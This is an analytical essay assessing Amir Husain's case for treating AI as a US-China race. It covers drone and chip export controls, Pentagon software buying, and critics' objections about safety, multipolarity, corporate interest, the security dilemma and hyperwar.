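Husain bases his argument about exports on the case of armed drones. After the attacks of September 2001, he said, American allies asked to buy the Predator, and Washington turned down about half a dozen of them. In their article, Allen and Husain name Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey as countries that faced delays or refusals. By 2018, according to Husain, all of these states were flying Chinese drones, and some were investing in factories to build them jointly with China. Paul Scharre added at the briefing that China accounted for 90% of international transfers of armed drones.

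Husain cared more about the lost data than the lost sales. A drone in service records what its sensors see and how it performs. Chinese experts could now collect such records from several wars "under legitimate cover" and use them to improve the next model, as the United States had long done with the weapons it sold to allies. If most of a weapon's value lies in its software, each US refusal to sell helps a rival improve its own weapons. Husain raised this as a question for discussion and did not say that America should always sell.

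Husain slightly oversimplified the history at the briefing. Turkey, for example, developed its own successful drones, so the article's explanation that the markets were lost to both "Chinese exports and indigenous development" is more accurate. In April 2018, a month after the briefing, the Trump administration relaxed its policy on drone exports. Changes in 2020 and 2025 loosened it further.

Computer chips are a harder test of the pattern seen with drones. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it later tightened the rules several times. If the pattern holds generally, China should have responded by building its own chips and taking the market.

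There are signs of this. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to smuggle in chips and make its own. In 2019, the task force described a precedent in the satellite industry. The United States had kept tight controls on space technology for three decades, yet China built its own satellite navigation system and landed a vehicle on the far side of the moon. Meanwhile, American companies' share of the commercial satellite industry fell from 83% in 1999 to 40% in 2018.

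Some critics even argue that the chip controls have helped China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and had apparently needed far less computing power. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* takes this as a sign that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them better. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the release also encouraged people who doubt that a country needs huge numbers of advanced chips to compete at the frontier.

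But China has not replaced the chips it lost. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith compares American production of about 6.9 million advanced chips in 2026 with the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading maker. Feith supports the controls, but he also points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the chip shortage their main constraint. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, asks in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* where China would be if it had the chips as well as the engineers and the electricity. That is the right comparison because DeepSeek's methods would also have worked with more chips, so its success does not show that the shortage helped.

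Drones are a poor guide to chips. Several countries could build a serviceable drone within a few years, while the most advanced chips depend on machines and factories that only a handful of companies can supply. Drone makers can also learn from how customers use their drones, but chipmakers learn much less about the models their customers train. Husain's argument also concerned allies, whereas the chip rules were aimed first at China.

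It applies better to the rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that American companies will now need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department believes that buyers there are more likely than most to pass chips on to other countries. The rule also restricts sales to overseas data centres, to stop Chinese companies from training models on chips they cannot import. The rule addresses real loopholes, but if licences are slow, some of the affected customers may turn to Huawei once it has chips to spare.

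The task force had tried to avoid this problem in 2019 by proposing narrow controls that 10 to 15 like-minded countries would agree on together. That December, CNAS (2019) called for controls on AI hardware in its own blueprint. Husain had joined CNAS's AI task force, but Scharre had said at its launch that members would not necessarily have to endorse joint recommendations, so the blueprint is not evidence that Husain had changed his mind.

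The US government has recently both restricted and loosened chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market, and in July it allowed them. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

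The government now also has a programme to promote AI sales to friendly countries. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, written by supporters of the policy, describes the American AI Exports Program, which began taking proposals from groups of companies in April 2026. The government can offer them loans and diplomatic help. This is close to what Husain wanted in 2018, when he asked whether spreading "smart assets" among allies might be a good thing.

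### Buying software, and sharing data

Husain was at his most practical on military purchasing. He told the briefing about a meeting with NATO's deputy secretary general, who had asked him what the alliance should do about AI. Husain replied that NATO took five to seven years to buy anything, while in his field there was "a revolution every 60 days", so seven years was 40 generations. (Work assured the reporters that the universe would still be around by then.)

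Husain said new companies struggled to get security clearances for their staff and buildings, or even to find out whom to talk to. He also complained that the Pentagon certified a system all at once or not at all, which suits a tank better than software that changes every few weeks. Husain had products to sell, but the task force, which had a wider membership, reached similar conclusions. It described an Air Force event that cut the time for awarding a contract from 90 days to under 15 minutes and paid 51 start-ups a total of $3.5 million by credit card. It also noted that this was small compared with the Pentagon's 81 major software programmes, which had budgets of $17.9 billion.

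Policy on buying software has since moved in the direction Husain wanted. In 2020 the Pentagon created a separate purchasing route for software, with frequent updates instead of one final delivery. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the standard route for new software. A directive alone cannot shorten the wait for a clearance, and the task force had warned that resistance came from the "bureaucratic middle", the officials who make the daily decisions.

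The government has set up separate offices rather than a single national AI centre. The Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 and later merged it into a larger office for data and AI. A law that took effect in January 2021 created a White House office to coordinate AI research across the government. Neither has had close to NASA's budget or independence.

On data, Husain wanted the government to pay for datasets as valuable as China's camera footage but compatible with American values. He did not say what they should contain. The task force suggested data on health care, farming and transport, with privacy protections. It also noted that a 2019 law requiring agencies to publish their data in usable form came without funding. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 by ordering the Energy Department to build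 a platform for training AI on the government's scientific data. Much of that data comes from national laboratories and involves no surveillance.

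## How strong are the objections to treating AI as a race?

Most critics of the AI race are responding to politicians, technology companies or the race metaphor itself, and do not mention Husain. Two do cite him, though neither wrote a full rebuttal. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed the Foreign Policy article by Allen and Husain in 2018, and Paul Scharre, who had spoken alongside Husain at the CNAS briefing, cited "On Hyperwar" in 2021. Husain's side of the argument comes from what he wrote and said between 2017 and 2021, mostly for other purposes, and he may have changed his mind since.

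### Racing and safety

In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Scharre argues that the real danger to each country is a rush to deploy unsafe AI, rather than falling behind. He fears that the perception of a race will push every country into this rush, so that each endangers itself as much as its opponents. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), dated twelve days after Allen and Husain's article, had already warned that a race, or even talk of one, might encourage developers to cut corners.

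In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) explains why armed forces might accept unsafe systems. They tolerate a high rate of accidents, which caused nearly 32% of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but, under time pressure, carried out only 33. In April 2000, the same condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. AI is even harder to test, because machine learning can fail in ways engineers have not seen before. In 2019, the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI would be safe.

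The Osprey is good evidence that haste can cause deaths, but its developers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a rival. A more recent statement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is better evidence about racing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him calling military AI a race and saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend). Scharre had warned about very nearly this trade-off between speed and safety.

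Allen and Husain barely touch on the problem in their 2017 article. They tell readers to resist "AI alarmists like Elon Musk", who had compared building AI to summoning a demon and blamed it for a coming world war. They also ask the government to consider competitiveness when it makes rules for AI, as Gulf News' reprint shows. This doesn't answer Scharre, who also sees no need to fear a robot uprising. It doesn't fully answer Musk either, because they treat his warning about the race as a fear of machines. Three days after Putin's speech to schoolchildren, Musk had written that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

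Allen and Husain said more in *AI Will Change War* (2021), a talk to a Pentagon programme. They presented America's task, in the words of the organisers' summary, as adopting "safer, more explainable AI systems to maintain our competitive edge". They now treated safety as part of winning, which is reasonable because a weapon that misidentifies its targets is of little use. Scharre also calls reliable systems a long-run strength. But the rest of the summary is mostly about speed. Allen said that the United States must adopt the technology early or make slower decisions than its opponents. Husain's points were about cost, efficiency and unmanned systems, and he closed by urging decision makers to explore deeper uses of AI. Neither man seems to have said what the country should do when making a system safe takes longer than a rival is likely to wait.

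Husain's complaints about slow military buying are easier to defend. A programme can rush testing and still be slow overall. Scharre notes that the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to get from conception to operational use. Awarding contracts and granting engineers security clearances faster, as Husain wanted, would not have to shorten testing.

Scharre's objection is therefore strong against the 2017 article and weaker against what Husain said elsewhere. It is also an argument about how to compete, since Scharre writes that the United States should compete in AI. Arbel and Tokson accept that companies would feel commercial pressure to hurry even if nobody talked about China.

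### The missing finish line

Horowitz objects in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, his 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review, that the value of being first in a technology depends on how fast others can copy it. Stealth aircraft have only military uses and are very hard to build, so the American lead has lasted. Railways also changed warfare, but merchants wanted them too, and dense networks soon spread across many countries. If AI is more like railways than stealth aircraft, a lead in it will be brief.

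The space race was a contest between two governments, run for national purposes. Horowitz thinks a better comparison for AI is the competition in steel, chemicals and electricity in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, when Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all took part and companies did much of the work. In *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he predicts many AI arms races, with Canada, France and Singapore among the possible contenders, rather than a single one between Washington and Beijing.

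Inventing a technology first also doesn't guarantee the benefit. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but mainly used its planes as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. Horowitz worries that the United States will become the next Royal Navy, ahead in the technology but behind in using it. More research money, which is central to Allen and Husain's programme, would not prevent that.

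Arbel and Tokson add that a leader in AI can help its competitors advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

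Husain might well agree with much of this, because he and Allen made a similar case themselves. Their August 2018 essay "AI Will Change the Balance of Power", published by the U.S. Naval Institute, starts from the old assumption that a country's conventional strength depends on how many soldiers it can put in the field and keep there. If machines can do soldiers' work, population stops being a reliable guide. Allen and Husain draw six implications:

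- Small, rich countries will matter more. The United Arab Emirates had already projected force as far as Libya with hired troops and a few advanced systems.
- Insurgents will have cheap autonomous weapons. Thirteen drones had recently attacked Russian bases in Syria, and although the Russians defeated them, Allen and Husain ask how a larger attack under AI control would have gone.
- Regional powers with nuclear weapons will be freer to act against their neighbours without using those weapons.
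- Large rivals will be able to modernise ageing forces cheaply, as China was doing with its old jets.
- Privacy may collapse in many parts of the world.
- Precise and expendable machines should kill fewer civilians, but that may make wars easier to sell to voters.

Only the point about ageing forces mainly concerns large rivals such as China. Allen and Husain write of a "strong drift toward multipolarity" and warn that relative advantage can shift quickly once value lies in things that are easy to replicate. This matches Horowitz's view of many players with short leads, and it is hard to reconcile with a race between two countries that one of them wins. It is also in tension with their advice on exports. In 2017 they complained that Washington had delayed or denied its allies' requests for drones. Nine months later they named the Emirates and Qatar, both American partners, as examples of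 small states that could upset the balance of power. Selling to such countries might keep them friendly, but it would also speed up the change the essay describes.

Allen and Husain still conclude that the United States must invest more in research, and that follows just as well from a contest of many players, because a country with ten capable rivals has at least as much reason to invest as a country with one. But its priorities should then be different, with more weight on defences against cheap drones and less on a general lead over China.

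The two-country picture has held up better than Horowitz expected, though he did write that AI would help the rich get richer if computing power became too expensive for most. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, far less than its largest American rivals. Few other countries have companies that can spend even as much as Alibaba. The most advanced models have come mainly from the United States and China, the two main competitors in building AI. Many others compete in using it, and open-weight models have let everyone else follow some months behind.

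AI may have a finish line after all, because a system that could improve itself might extend its owner's lead faster than anyone else could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since returns on research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still be scarce. Horowitz also thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead. The question isn't settled, and if they are wrong, AI is more like a race than it looked in 2017. But Allen and Husain did not rely on this possibility. They wrote about keeping the lead in industry and defence, which is a contest without an end, so the objection that AI has no finish line is stronger against later versions of the race. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025, for example, says the country must win this race "just like we won the space race".

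### Who gains from the story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan to support requests that included looser copyright rules.

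People also use the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls on chips so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The goal of winning the race therefore does little to help a government choose between these policies.

Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the think tanks that the article describes as shaping President Biden's policy. The article also draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent of the 2018 warning about corner-cutting. The article does not name Husain, but he fits its pattern as the founder of an AI company that sold to the Pentagon. His requests fit it less well, because more green cards and university grants would have helped SparkCognition's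 competitors as much as SparkCognition, and he was not asking to escape a particular safety law.

A self-interested story can still be true, so the better test is what China is doing. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for about two decades, says the two countries are running different races. American companies are chasing AGI, while Beijing mostly wants AI good enough to use across its industries. His best evidence is China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington approved the sales. He estimates they are about twice as good as Huawei's, and a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought them, but China preferred to keep the customers for its own chipmakers.

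That argument is persuasive about AGI, but Husain did not accuse China of racing towards AGI. He warned about industry and weapons, and adopting AI widely in industry is a way of competing in the sense he meant. China's refusal of the chips also suggests that it is preparing for a long rivalry.

Two other specialists, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), reject the label but do not dismiss the rivalry. Kyle Chan says the idea of a race "flattens everything". R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, thinks both sides use the idea to advance other aims, Americans more than Chinese. But he also says that the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China", which would mean that American companies exaggerated the race but did not invent it.

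### Who started it, and who could stop it

Critics also argue that talk of an AI race can cause one. Arbel and Tokson explain this through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Each round of spending then looks like proof that the threat was real. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the process could work.

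Husain answered this kind of criticism at the CNAS briefing in 2018. He said the competition was "not something that the U.S. is initiating" and that, whatever one made of Putin's remark about ruling the world, the Russians were "not stopping". In his article with Allen, he had been equally certain that Russia and China would "do what they must for their national security".

His evidence at that point in the briefing was all Russian. He mentioned videos of a robot called FEDOR, which kept gaining new abilities, and a speech Putin had given two weeks earlier with an animation of nuclear weapons falling towards Florida. The speech was threatening, but it is weak evidence about AI and no evidence about China. The claim about who started the race is also doubtful. In 2014 the Pentagon had announced its Third Offset strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia through new technology, with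 AI and autonomy at its centre. Its chief advocate, Robert Work, was sitting next to Husain and told the same briefing that China had decided in 1996 to offset America's strengths. Each side can find an earlier move by the other, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

"They won't stop" is a stronger argument, because it does not depend on who began. Neither China nor Russia shows any sign of giving up military AI, and a country that stopped alone would be taking a real risk. But Husain's premise does not rule out agreements on particular dangers, as the space race shows. In 1967, the year after NASA's share of the federal budget peaked, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit, and both kept trying to reach the moon.

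China also limits its own AI companies. According to Graylin, Chinese regulators have checked 700 to 800 models before release, and developers are liable for harm they cause. He calls it "complete BS" that China would race ahead if America slowed down. He overstates the case, because the checks cover political messaging as well as safety, and a government can censor chatbots while building autonomous weapons as fast as it can. Still, the rules contradict the idea that any American regulation gives China an advantage.

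Cooperation between the two governments has made little progress. Graylin says Trump and Xi Jinping discussed safety guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. He sees a shared interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and proposes hotlines, warnings about security holes, and blocks on laboratory machines that could make dangerous viruses. These measures would not require either country to stop competing. Husain has reason to want them too, because he fears insurgents with autonomous weapons.

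### Can Husain have the space race without the arms race?

At the briefing, Work compared AI to the space race and wanted a national response, but said that the task force would not proceed "as though we're in an A.I. arms race with China". He also called China the "pacing competitor", the rival against which America measures itself, and put the economy ahead of the military.

By the usual academic definition he was right. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's test, under which an arms race requires rival states' military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with the normal 4–5%. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget, which is far too little to qualify. Even so, Scharre sees a danger of an "arms race in speed". If one side lets machines make decisions so that it can act faster, the other must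 do the same or lose, and both end up with less control over their own forces. Scharre cites "On Hyperwar" on this point.

Scharre compares the problem to computerised share trading, where programs reacting to one another in milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Nobody can halt a war that way, so the states involved would have to agree on limits among themselves.

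Most of what Husain asked for fits the model of the space race. Grants, visas and better universities make a country stronger without directly threatening anyone, and China could copy them all without making Americans less safe. Hyperwar is different because only relative speed counts. In the 2021 talk, Allen wanted American forces to act so quickly that opponents would have no time to decide anything and would suffer a "moral collapse". An opponent who expects that will hand more decisions to machines, and the United States will then have to speed up again.

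Allen and Husain saw some of this danger. In their August 2018 essay, they ask, without answering, whether wars that cost fewer lives might lead to more conflict and "escalatory reprisals". But they also write that nobody can ignore the advantages of faster decisions in battle. Husain can separate the two races when he lists his policies, but not easily when he explains why they are urgent, because one of his main reasons is the fear of losing a very fast war.

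Scharre's remedies include better testing, openness about how each country tests, and talks between rivals. Husain could accept all of these without giving up the comparison with Apollo. Scharre also wants people to keep effective control of combat. Husain expected them to do so in peacetime and in small conflicts, but his theory implies that a side that waits for a person to decide in a major war may lose.
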